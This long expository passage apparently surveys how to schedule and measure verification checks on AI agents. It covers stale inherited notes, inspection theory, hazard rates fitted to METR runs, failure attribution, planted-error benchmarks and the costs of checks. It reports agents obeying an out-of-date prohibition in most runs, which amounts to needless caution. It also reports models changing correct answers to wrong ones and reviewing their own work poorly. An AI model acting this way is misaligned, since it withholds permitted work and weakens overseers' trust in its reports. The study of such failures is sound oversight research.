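A harness could instead give the agent a limited number of checks and let it decide where to use them. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* with an agent that inherits six one-line notes about a company's growth. Each note links to the full record behind it. The agent may open two records before choosing among five actions.

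One note contained a warning to the company not to repeat a targeted discount that had lost customers. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn the warning, but the note still included it. The agent would see the newer record only if it opened the link. A competitor then cut its prices, which made a discount tempting.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the record behind a note's warning in only 20% of runs. When Nakayashiki removed the warning, they opened the same record in 67%. The agents seem to have treated the firm prohibition as settled and used their checks elsewhere. In the 150 runs where the warning was out of date, they followed it 77% of the time. Agents that had opened the record made the decision it supported in all 32 cases, while agents that hadn't did so in 2 of 118.

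In another condition, the harness replaced one of the agent's two choices with the critical record. The number of checks stayed the same, but decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. With ten other models, matching decisions rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

The agents reached the critical record less often than random choice would have when they could open one, two or three records, and more often when they could open four. They reached it in 5% of runs with one record, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four, compared with 17%, 33%, 50% and 67% for random choice.

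These results don't prove that the agents chose badly overall, because Nakayashiki wrote the outdated warning into the test and didn't measure how often warnings go out of date in practice. When the warning was still accurate, opening its record changed almost no decisions. If one warning in twenty were out of date, forcing agents to open the record would correct about 4 decisions in 100, and the record they would have opened instead might help more.

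A follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), examined how agents choose which record to check. Each agent had a current plan and an alternative, and could open one record. Without further instructions, agents opened the record behind the current plan in 88.3% of checks and the discount record, which was relevant to the alternative, in 1.7%. The notes named the active plan by a single letter. Agents opened the discount record in 88% of runs when that letter pointed to the discount plan and in 10% when it pointed to the other plan. The first analysis reported a much smaller effect because it mixed up which letter stood for which plan, but a preregistered repeat confirmed the corrected result.

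Opening the record behind the current plan is sensible because it may show that the plan is wrong. But an agent that opens only that record doesn't learn whether the plan it rejected is now better.

### Who should choose the checks

Instructions can change what an agent checks. In the first study, the agent received a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on an action it is considering. With two records to open, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the newest record beside each note didn't help. But the rule suited this test especially well, because the outdated warning was about the same action that had become tempting.

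Models also differ widely in how they respond to the wording of an instruction. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 5 opened the critical record in 0 of 40 runs when the notes named it by its identifier, and in 40 of 40 when they described what kind of record to look for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed both instructions every time. When the identifier was added after the description, Opus 5 almost never followed the description, but adding a line that said the operator had set the instruction made it do so again. In a test that continued to a decision, the description moved Opus 5 towards the current record but moved Claude Fable 5.1 away from it.

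It therefore seems safer for the harness to choose and run the most important checks itself, so that they don't depend on the agent's plan or on how a model interprets an instruction. Some of these checks are easy to specify in advance, such as one before every payment and one before the agent submits its work. The agent can still use any remaining budget as it chooses.

Others depend on the run. The harness in the first study could replace the agent's choice with the right record only because Nakayashiki knew which one was critical. A real harness could ask the agent which actions it is considering and open the records behind any notes that forbid them. It would have to match notes to actions, probably with another language model, and would still miss outdated notes that don't state a limit.

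## Machines that wear out, and whether agents do

Nearly every calculation so far has given each step the same chance of going wrong. Machines often don't behave this way. A pump with worn seals, for example, is more likely to fail next week than a new one. Reliability engineers call the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard. In an agent run, the hazard is the per-step error rate e. If it rises during the run, checks should come closer together, and if it falls, they should spread out. Since 2025, researchers have interpreted data from the same organisation's agent tests as showing constant, falling or rising hazards.

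### Checks on a machine that fails silently

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best times to check an ageing machine in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the 1963 model. The machine starts in working order and fails at a random time, and nobody knows about the failure until the next check. Each check costs c, takes no time and is always correct. The owner loses u per unit of time from the failure until the next check. *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) gives a safety valve as an example of such a machine.

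Let F(t) be the chance that the machine has failed by time t, and f(t) the rate at which F grows. Suppose the owner moves the check at time t_i slightly later. Any failure since the previous check then stays hidden a little longer. But if the machine fails during the extra moment, the owner finds out at t_i instead of t_{i+1}, which saves one check and the loss over the whole next gap. In the best schedule these two effects cancel out, which gives

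t_{i+1} − t_i = [F(t_i) − F(t_{i−1})] / f(t_i) − c/u.

The owner calculates each gap from the one before, but has to find the first check time by trial and error. If that time is slightly too late, a later gap comes out longer than the one before it. If it is slightly too early, the gaps eventually become negative.

If the hazard h is constant, a machine that passes a check is as good as new. The owner then faces the same problem after every check, so the best gaps between checks are all equal. When h is small, the best gap is about √(2c/(uh)), which is Young's formula for the time between saves on a computer.

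When a machine's hazard (its failure rate while it is still working) rises with age, the best gaps between checks get shorter. In an example from Kaio and Osaki, a machine lasts 200 days on average, a check costs as much as 20 days of hidden failure, and the hazard starts at zero and climbs towards 1% a day. The best schedule puts the first check after about 123 days, followed by gaps of 77, 70, 67, 65 and 64 days.

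### A rule for each moment

Trial and error is awkward, and the method for finding the first check assumes a type of failure distribution that excludes a falling hazard. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified the problem by treating checks as a continuous density, a number of checks per unit of time. Kaio and Osaki developed this into a formula that works for any hazard h(t). The gap around time t should be about

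√(2c / (u × h(t))).

In the example with the ageing machine, this schedule cost 0.5% more than the best one. Another shortcut, which makes a failure equally likely in every gap between checks, cost 0.3% more. Kaio and Osaki concluded that people should use whichever method is most convenient.

Munford added a second cost model, for a production process whose failure time nobody can reconstruct. The factory then has to scrap or rework everything it has made since the last good check. The same thing happens when an agent rolls back, so the 2 disappears, as it did for silent errors on a computer. With costs measured in steps of work, the best interval between an agent's checks is about

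√(c / e(t)),

the square-root rule with the error rate at that point in the run.

Suppose an agent run has 40 steps, with an error rate e of 1% per step in the first half and 4% in the second, and a perfect check takes as much work as one step. The rule gives an interval of √(1/0.01) = 10 steps in the first half and √(1/0.04) = 5 in the second, so a fourfold rise in the error rate halves the interval. The expected work is equivalent to 53.8 steps. Checking every fifth step throughout raises it to 54.7, an increase of less than 2%.

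If the designer instead expects the error rate to fall, and so checks every fifth step at first and every tenth step later, the work rises to 58.3. An even interval is therefore safer when nobody knows whether the error rate will rise or fall.

When checks can miss failures, the best gaps between them are uneven even if the hazard is constant. Kaio and Osaki show that the first gap should be longer than the others, which should all be equal. This is because the machine is known to work at the start, but may have an undetected failure after it passes a check. In an example with a hazard of 2% and inspectors who miss 10% of failures, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and the others follow every 13.4 units. This result would apply to an agent if each check covered the whole run so far.

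*Optimal and heuristic inspection schedules for multistage production systems* (1997) considers a line with several stages and one inspection facility that can switch quickly between them. A working stage breaks down in any period with a fixed probability, then stays down until the next inspection restores it. If downtime costs the same at two stages, the one that breaks down four times as often probably needs about twice as many inspections, by reasoning like that behind the square-root rule. A person who reviews several agents working in parallel has a similar problem.

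In this model, the chance that a working stage fails in the next period stays constant, but the chance that a stage is already down rises with each period since the last visit. Researchers can easily confuse these two probabilities when they measure agents.

### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation, gives agents tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and compares their success with the time people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, that an agent may have a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with the length of the task, with the time horizon as its half-life, so doubling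 the length would square the chance of success.

This predicts that a model's 80% horizon is about 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Judging from a chart, he thought the constant hazard fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number, but he didn't run a formal statistical comparison.

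In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve from survival analysis that allows the hazard to change, the Weibull curve:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises with t if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. With κ = 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time t doubles. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no different.

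This convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to give up the constant hazard. However, the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's, with a better fit for seven models and a worse fit for seven. The two curves nearly agree around 50% success but differ widely at high reliability. According to Ord, the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Neither he nor Hamilton thought the data were enough to determine which curve was right.

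### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose that at every task length, half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one.

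| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of getting through the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 75% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 88% |

The hard tasks contribute almost no successes at the longer lengths, so the overall success curve increasingly describes the easy tasks. This makes the agent appear to become more reliable as it works. Ord warned about this in a 2025 footnote, and Hamilton wrote that task length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

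*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) is a November paper separate from the one by Zhao and colleagues. It shows that even a perfectly measured falling curve across tasks is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted κ was 0.53, close to the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord that agents' hazard falls.

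### What a second run reveals

Running each task more than once can distinguish these cases. In the invented example, if the agent attempts every one-hour task twice, both attempts succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. If every one-hour task had the same 60% chance of success, both attempts would succeed on only 36% of tasks.

The 45% is also the success rate on two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so a single run reaches the risk of two one-hour runs in less than two hours. If the hazard falls, it takes more than two hours.

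Zhao turns this into a test that compares two curves. One gives the chance that a single run succeeds at each task length, and the other gives the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. The horizontal distance between the curves, counted in doublings of task length, is 1 if the hazard is constant. It is at least 1 if the average hazard since the start of the task never rises. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve, the distance is 1/κ.

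The test can distinguish agents with identical success curves. The table shows three agents from Zhao's analysis, each at the length where it succeeds half the time.

| Hazard within each task | κ within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

### Results from METR's repeated runs

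METR published the outcomes of individual runs in two releases, the first covering 170 tasks and the second 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent. Zhao uses "frontier models" to mean those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, though most now have successors.

Runs that start together may fail for a shared reason, such as a server problem. They would then agree more often, which would look like a rising hazard in the test. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, at least an hour apart. The table shows the results for the ten cases with enough such pairs.

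| Release | Model | Distance in doublings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| First | o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| First | GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| First | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| First | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |
| Second | Claude 4 Opus | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| Second | o3 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| Second | GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
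| Second | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 |

In the first release, all five intervals are below 1, which is evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In the second release, three of the five are below 1. No model in Zhao's main analyses had an interval entirely above 1, which would have been evidence of a falling hazard.

The result for the second release depends on which tasks are included, because METR timed people on some tasks and had only estimates of human times for others. With both kinds of task and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten frontier models had intervals below 1. With only the timed tasks, none did. Zhao could analyse six models with only the estimated tasks, and none of those did either. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which explains part of the change. But the median distance across all models also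 differed: it was 0.66 with both kinds of task, 0.78 with the timed tasks and 0.98 with the estimated ones. The combined figure is lower than either separate one, so part of the apparent rise may come from combining two kinds of task, though the sets of models also differed.

Zhao cites two other analyses that support parts of the argument. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The agents' chances of success therefore vary widely from task to task, which makes it risky to infer a hazard from the curve. Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon was about 2.3 times shorter if four runs in a row had to succeed, whereas a constant hazard would have made it four times shorter.

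### How far the test can be trusted

The test assumes that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty, that the type of curve METR uses fits the overall success rates, and that runs of the same task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. Zhao could not verify any of these assumptions from the data. For example, if METR had rerun the harder long tasks more often, the distance could have come out too large. Random errors in the recorded human times would also make it too large, so the case for a rising hazard may be stronger than it looks. The intervals do not account for the number of models tested. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, which the author then checked.

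The most important assumption is that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for another two hours. METR never observed the same task at two lengths. A task that takes a person four hours may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour task because it is harder from the first step. The test would then show the same result as for a rising hazard, even if the agent's error rate never changed during a run. Zhao accepts that METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and proposes running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

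METR's runs therefore no longer support a falling hazard, and they weakly favour a rising one. They are also scored on whether the agent completed the task, not on whether each step was right, so a successful run may include mistakes that the agent corrected. The spacing of checks depends on the chance of a first error at each step, which has to be measured differently.

### Step accuracy that falls during a run

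*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) scored individual steps in 10,664 runs by nine models. The tasks were synthetic, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a short text, so a program could check the answers exactly. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were already old at the time of the study in September 2026. In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concluded that the hazard rises during a run.

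That doesn't follow, because the average includes steps that came after an earlier mistake. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from an error. If every step after the first error in the twenty-step run were also wrong, the average step accuracy would fall from 89% over the first seven steps to 60% over the last seven, even though e stayed at 3%. The production stages in the 1997 paper follow the same pattern: their hazard is constant, but the chance that they are already down rises.

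The drop is smaller than this explanation predicts. If all of Mittal's runs had the same constant hazard and no agent ever recovered, an accuracy of 0.58 in the first third would imply about 0.05 in the last third, but the observed figure was 0.44. Either the runs must have differed greatly, with some models going wrong almost immediately and others hardly ever, or agents must have recovered more often than Mittal suggests. Either way, the two averages don't show how the chance of a first error changes.

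Mittal's projections have a related problem and are not a sound basis for planning checks. The paper combines an average per-step reliability of 0.61 with the compounding formula and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks. But 0.61^8 is only 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. A 42% success rate after eight steps would require a per-step reliability of about 90%, and 24% after a hundred steps would require 98.6%. Mittal may have averaged separate projections for each model and task, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average high. That would again mix easy and hard tasks into one curve.

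One of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence of a rising hazard. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. If the hazard were constant, the success rate on sixteen links should be the square of the rate on eight. The table shows the results for the three largest open models.

| Model | Success on 8 links | Constant-hazard prediction for 16 | Success on 16 links |
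|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |

A mixture of easy and hard chains, each with a constant hazard, could only raise the success rate on sixteen-link chains above the prediction, so it cannot explain these shortfalls. The other six models had already failed most of the eight-link chains, so their results are little evidence either way. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have attempted only about fifteen chains of each length, and the sharp drop may be specific to this task. In 21% of Mittal's runs, the model gave at least one reply that the harness couldn't read as an action, and this was more common in longer runs.

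Other tests that scored single steps found no steady rise in errors. The error rate in Towers of Hanoi stayed stable as the puzzle grew, but each call started without the earlier transcript, so the test could not detect any effect of a long run. In Checkers Jumping, the errors fell mostly on a few difficult moves. When errors cluster like this, checks should go at the difficult steps rather than at gradually changing intervals.

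### What each answer means for spacing

If later parts of a task are harder, the chance of a first error rises and the gaps between checks should shrink. If the early steps are riskier, for example because the agent may misunderstand the request, the first check should come early and the gaps should widen. The table shows both cases for the twenty-step run with a perfect check. All three versions have the same 54% chance of finishing without an error. The rising version uses κ = 2, in line with many of Zhao's estimates for the second release, and the falling one uses κ = 0.6, Ord's typical value for agents.

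| Hazard | Best checks after steps | Expected work | Expected work with a check every fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Rising | 8, 13, 17, 20 | 27.7 | 28.0 |
| Falling | 3, 8, 14, 20 | 27.8 | 28.0 |

In a run this short, whether the hazard rises or falls hardly affects where checks belong. Using the schedule for a rising hazard when the hazard is falling would raise the work to 29.2, so a wrong guess adds more work than a right one removes. The difference matters more in long runs. Between step 20 and step 200, the rising hazard would grow tenfold and the best interval would shrink to about a third. The falling hazard would drop to 40% of its earlier value, and the best interval would grow by more than half.

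The evidence that the hazard falls during real runs is weak. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error came 0.18 of the way through. A constant hazard would produce such early errors only if about one run in forty were free of errors, which seems too pessimistic for agents that people use. But an agent that has gone wrong can keep working for a long time, like the one that waited 81 turns for a reply, and an error that lengthens the run in this way seems to come early.

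The hazard might also rise with the length of the transcript, regardless of the agent's position in the task. The harness could then start a fresh context from each accepted state. Suppose e is 1% at the first step after a fresh start and rises by one percentage point with every step. With a fresh start at each check, the segments are all alike, so equal gaps are best again. A twenty-step run checked every fourth step would take 27.7 steps of work. Without fresh starts, e would reach 20% by the last step, and the run would take about 37 steps of work even with the best spacing.

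That saving assumes that a fresh start loses nothing the agent needs, which Mittal's results suggest is optimistic. When Mittal shortened the history the agent could see, success fell more steeply as runs got longer. Giving the agent all the operations in a single turn left the decline about as steep as before. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline, though the shortened history may have left out something important.

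If accuracy falls only because earlier errors persist, checks should stay evenly spaced, because a rollback removes an error along with its effects. In that case, a designer who uses average step accuracy to set the interval would check far too often. In the version of the twenty-step run where errors persist, about 40% of the last seven steps are wrong. With e = 40%, the square-root rule gives a check every one or two steps, instead of every five or six.

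## Measuring error rates, detection and cost in real runs

Mittal's averages were poor estimates of the chance of a first error because they included every step that an earlier error had already spoiled. Designers who measure their own agents can make the same mistake, and the other inputs to the models are just as easy to get wrong.

### Counting first errors

To estimate the per-step error rate e, someone has to mark the first wrong step in each run of a sample. The estimate is the number of first errors divided by the total number of steps, counting each run's steps up to and including its first error, or all of its steps if it has none.

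Suppose an agent attempts the twenty-step run 100 times without checks, and about 46 attempts go wrong. Across all the attempts, the agent takes about 1,520 steps up to and including the first mistake, or to the end if there is none. Dividing 46 by 1,520 gives the correct error rate per step, 3%. Dividing by all 2,000 steps gives 2.3%. If every step after a mistake is also wrong and the designer counts them all as errors, the result is 26%.

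A designer also has to define a step the same way when measuring e and when setting the interval between checks. Several agents may act in the same round, as they did in 597 of the 6,257 runs used to test an error-finding method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). If a designer measures e per action but counts the interval in rounds of three actions, the checks will be three times too far apart.

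Deciding what counts as an error is harder. Many researchers look for the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition leaves out mistakes that the agent repaired itself. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually recovered from their mistakes, so a count based on failed runs would have missed most of the runs with mistakes. The interval formula needs the rate of mistakes still present when the check runs, and counting every mistake would overstate that rate because some are gone by then. A designer can estimate it by recording how many steps each mistake lasted.

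Failures of the surrounding software need a separate rule. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) left out runs that failed only because a search service always timed out. But if an agent kept sending the same query after getting the same useless result, the paper marked every repeat as contributing to the failure. This distinction is useful for placing checks because a timeout is visible at once, like a crash, while pointless repetition can go unnoticed. For the error rate e, however, only the first repeat counts.

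Sometimes the sample contains no errors at all. The highest error rate that would still produce N clean steps in a row 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − e)^N = 0.05,

which is about 3/N. This is the rule of three. If an agent makes no error in 300 steps, e is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and with a check cost of 1 the best interval is at least about ten steps. Showing that e is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean steps. The rule assumes that the sample resembles the agent's future work. If the 300 steps came from fifteen attempts at one easy task, they say little about harder tasks.

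### Who marks the first wrong step

Reading long transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it, calling the task failure attribution. The best-known test is Who&When (2025), a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, where people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *AgenTracer* reported that the best reasoning models' accuracy at this task was generally below 10%.

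Scores have risen since, mostly because of better procedures. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 38.8% of runs by automatically generated teams and 18.9% of runs by human-designed teams. The paper's own method reached 46.0% and 29.1%. Deng and colleagues pooled both kinds of run and reported that the language model GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 17.9% of them when it read each run once, and in 52.7% with their method.

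Their method makes the model list which earlier results each step used, pick out suspicious steps, and trace where each problem came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared two rankings, and step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. The method identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had.

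A small error in locating the first wrong step has little effect on the estimate of e. GLM-5.2 came within three steps of the marked error in 68.5% of runs after a single reading, and in 71.7% with the full method. In the example with 100 attempts, marking every first error three steps too late would lower the estimate only from 3.0% to 2.8%. Exact labels matter more for learning which kinds of step go wrong.

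Noticing that a run contains an error affects the estimate of e far more than picking exactly the right step. Failure attribution starts from a run that has already failed, so it can't find mistakes in runs graded as successes. Human labels are also less certain than the benchmarks imply. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that several steps are often plausible causes of the same failure, and that models score low largely because benchmarks accept only one. For this reason, it helps to have two people label the same few dozen runs. If their labels differ by a step or two, e will hardly change, but if they disagree about whether a run went wrong, the uncertainty in e is about as large as their disagreement.

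### Planting errors to test a check

A designer can measure the detection probability d by taking segments known to be right, planting an error in a copy of each, and running the check on both versions. The share of altered copies that the check rejects is d, and the share of originals it rejects is the false-reject rate a.

The counts should be separate for each type of error. Suppose a check catches 95% of arithmetic slips and 40% of misread instructions. If half of the planted errors are of each type, the measured detection rate d is 67.5%. If four fifths of the agent's real errors are misread instructions and the rest are arithmetic slips, d in real runs is 51%.

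Both rates also have to be measured at the same setting of the check. In one part of *CatchBench*, a test of methods for auditing agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) fix false alarms at 5% and compare how many faults each method catches. On 82 planted cases of an agent using outdated information, the methods caught between 6% and 12%. Because of a flaw in how they planted the faults, they don't treat these results as evidence, but the range is far below the 80% assumed for the fallible check in the twenty-step run.

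Planted errors may be much easier to catch than natural ones. The largest collection of planted errors is *Who&When Pro*, with 12,326 failed runs. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point, inserts an error and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs that the error turned from success to failure, so the step that caused the failure is known for certain. The table shows how often three methods found the exact step.

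| Method | Natural failures | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 reads the run once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| GLM-5.2 traces how steps depend on each other | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Small trained model | 27.1% | 90.9% |

The first two rows come from Deng and colleagues, who used Who&When for the natural failures and 300 runs from *Who&When Pro* for the planted ones. Duan and colleagues built the small model, which looks at words and word fragments in each step and learns to tell which of two steps in the same run contains the error. Its result on natural failures is for the 218 in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which come from three agent systems. It did better on 126 runs from Who&When, at 37.5%.

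Some of the gap comes from run length and the amount of training data, not from how the errors arose. The planted runs have about 6 records each, compared with 27 steps in the 218 natural failures, and the small model had far more planted runs to learn from. But the planted errors do seem to be recognisable. Always naming the last step would have been right for 49.4% of them, compared with 2.3% of the natural failures. The small model still found 86.8% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the content words, so it must have relied largely on the form of the text.

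A checker built on a model similar to the agent's should also catch planted errors more often than natural ones. An agent makes a natural error because its model judged the wrong step to be right, and the checker may well make the same misjudgment. A planted error usually replaces a step the agent would have got right, so the checker can easily reject it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues propose five conditions that planted faults should meet before anyone relies on them:

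- The fault matches a documented type of failure.
- No trivial rule based on how the faults were made can find them.
- Runs with and without the fault are otherwise alike.
- The labels don't depend on any detector.
- People confirm that it is a real fault.

Their first set failed the second condition. They had redirected or removed links between steps, which broke a pattern that every untouched run followed, so a simple rule found all the altered steps. They found a similar leak in a collection of agent configurations, where the task was to spot unnecessary permissions. In one source, the permission the agent needed always came first, so a rule based only on order found all 510 unnecessary ones without a mistake. A designer can check for such leaks by testing whether position, length or formatting alone identifies the planted errors.

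Other researchers have tried to make planted errors more realistic. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) selected some of its planted errors to come early in the run, as decisive errors in Who&When tend to. *ParaRecover* (2026) mixes errors from real runs with 14 planted types, and adds further errors to runs that already contain one. The safest source of errors is the agent's own work. Suppose the fallible check examines 1,000 five-step segments and rejects 156, of which a person confirms that 113 were wrong. The person then reads 200 of the 844 accepted segments and finds 7 errors, which suggests about 30 misses in all. The estimate of d is 113/143, or 79%, but because the sample contains only 7 misses, the true value could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

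### Tests run by a program and judgments by a model

The matching program in the financial report experiment found more false figures than the model judge, but it had the right answers to compare with. Most checking programs can test only what someone thought to specify.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in *Opt-Verifier* using optimization problems, where a model turns a description in words into equations and code. The code can run without errors even when the equations describe the wrong problem. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to work out how much a network could carry and left out the rule that whatever flows into an intermediate point must flow out again, a mistake that would not trigger an error message.

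In their system, one model translates the equations back into a description and another compares that description with the original problem. Two more models put the numerical solution into words and look for absurdities. The system solved 64.3% of the problems across five collections, compared with 50.6% for OptiMUS, an earlier system that relies mainly on error messages to make corrections. The checks account for only part of the difference, because the new system also identifies the standard type of problem before it writes any equations.

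Model judges don't always do much better than fixed rules. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared checks on agent configurations by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are justified with the share of problems found. A model judge scored 0.695, a set of fixed rules 0.648, and flagging every permission 0.601. The researchers kept this judge out of the labelling, which they based largely on agreement between two other models. Those two would have had perfect detection because the labels came largely from their own agreement. A designer who labels errors with one model and then tests the same model as a checker will also get an inflated value of d.

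It is more useful to compare programs and judges by error type, weighted by how often the agent makes each type. A single detection rate for either means little, because a test suite may catch every crash but miss every misread instruction, and a judge may do the reverse.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

Rollback models assume that redone work is as likely to be right as the first attempt. In the financial report experiment, a third of the false figures that a handoff check caught were dropped rather than corrected.

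*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, May 2026) proposed measuring error detection and correction separately. Models answered mathematics and science questions, then revised their answers, either alone or in a five-round debate between three agents. The paper counted every changed answer as a detection, and also as a miscorrection if the new answer was wrong. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, models changed about 1% to 22% of their answers, and 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong.

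In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answers far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.2% against 1.3%), although they started with similar accuracy, 76% and 79%. Even if every changed answer had originally been wrong, GPT-4.1 would have caught no more than about 38% of its wrong answers per round, and Gemini about 6%.

Nilayam and colleagues state that fewer than 2% of the changes were miscorrections, meaning changes that started from a correct answer, but their own results don't fit this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 of about 580, and 43 of the new answers were right. Accuracy still fell by two percentage points, or about 12 answers, so about 55 of the changes must have turned a right answer into a wrong one, unless replies that the scoring program couldn't read distorted the totals.

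On that reading, GPT-4.1 changed 71 of its about 195 wrong answers and 55 of its 387 right ones, which gives d = 36% and a = 14%. It corrected 61% of the wrong answers it changed. The published miscorrection rate of 66% combines failed repairs with right answers made wrong, and a designer should count these separately. The models in the study are old and had no new evidence when they revised their answers. An agent that can rerun a test or reopen a file might do better.

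Suppose a perfect check runs after every fifth step of the twenty-step run, but a rejected segment comes out right only 30% of the time on each further attempt, instead of 86%. The expected work rises from 27.9 steps to 35.3. At 10% it rises to 57.9, and the agent should probably stop and ask for help after a few attempts. The best spacing changes less. At 30%, checking after every fourth step instead of every fifth saves less than one step.

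Measuring the repair rate is simple but takes computing time. The designer restores the state before each of a few dozen rejected segments, reruns the agent several times, and counts how often the result is right. Segments that fail on every rerun point to a fault in the plan or the instructions. Fixing such faults helps later runs. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions, its accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than without the diagnoses.

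### Tokens, delay and attention

Published figures for the time and cost of running checkers vary widely. The small model of Duan and colleagues takes about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, but it can only look for the error in a run that has already failed. The most expensive verifier that Ro and colleagues measured cost over 50 times as much as the output it checked.

The value of c also depends on whether it is measured in time or money. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds and uses 2 cents' worth of tokens, and a test suite takes ten minutes and uses almost no tokens. If c is measured in time, it is 30, and the best interval at e = 3% is about 20 steps. If it is measured in money, it is close to zero, and the agent should run the tests after every step. A designer has to decide what an hour of delay is worth before calculating the interval, or run the tests in the background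 while the agent works ahead.

A noisy judge may need several calls before its verdict is reliable. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that must meet several criteria, each with its own verifier and price. The number of calls needed to accept an answer scales with the inverse square of the gap between its average score and the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.5, an answer that averages 0.6 needs sixteen times as many calls as one that averages 0.9. Rejecting an answer costs less because failing one criterion is enough, which is another reason to run the cheap verifiers first.

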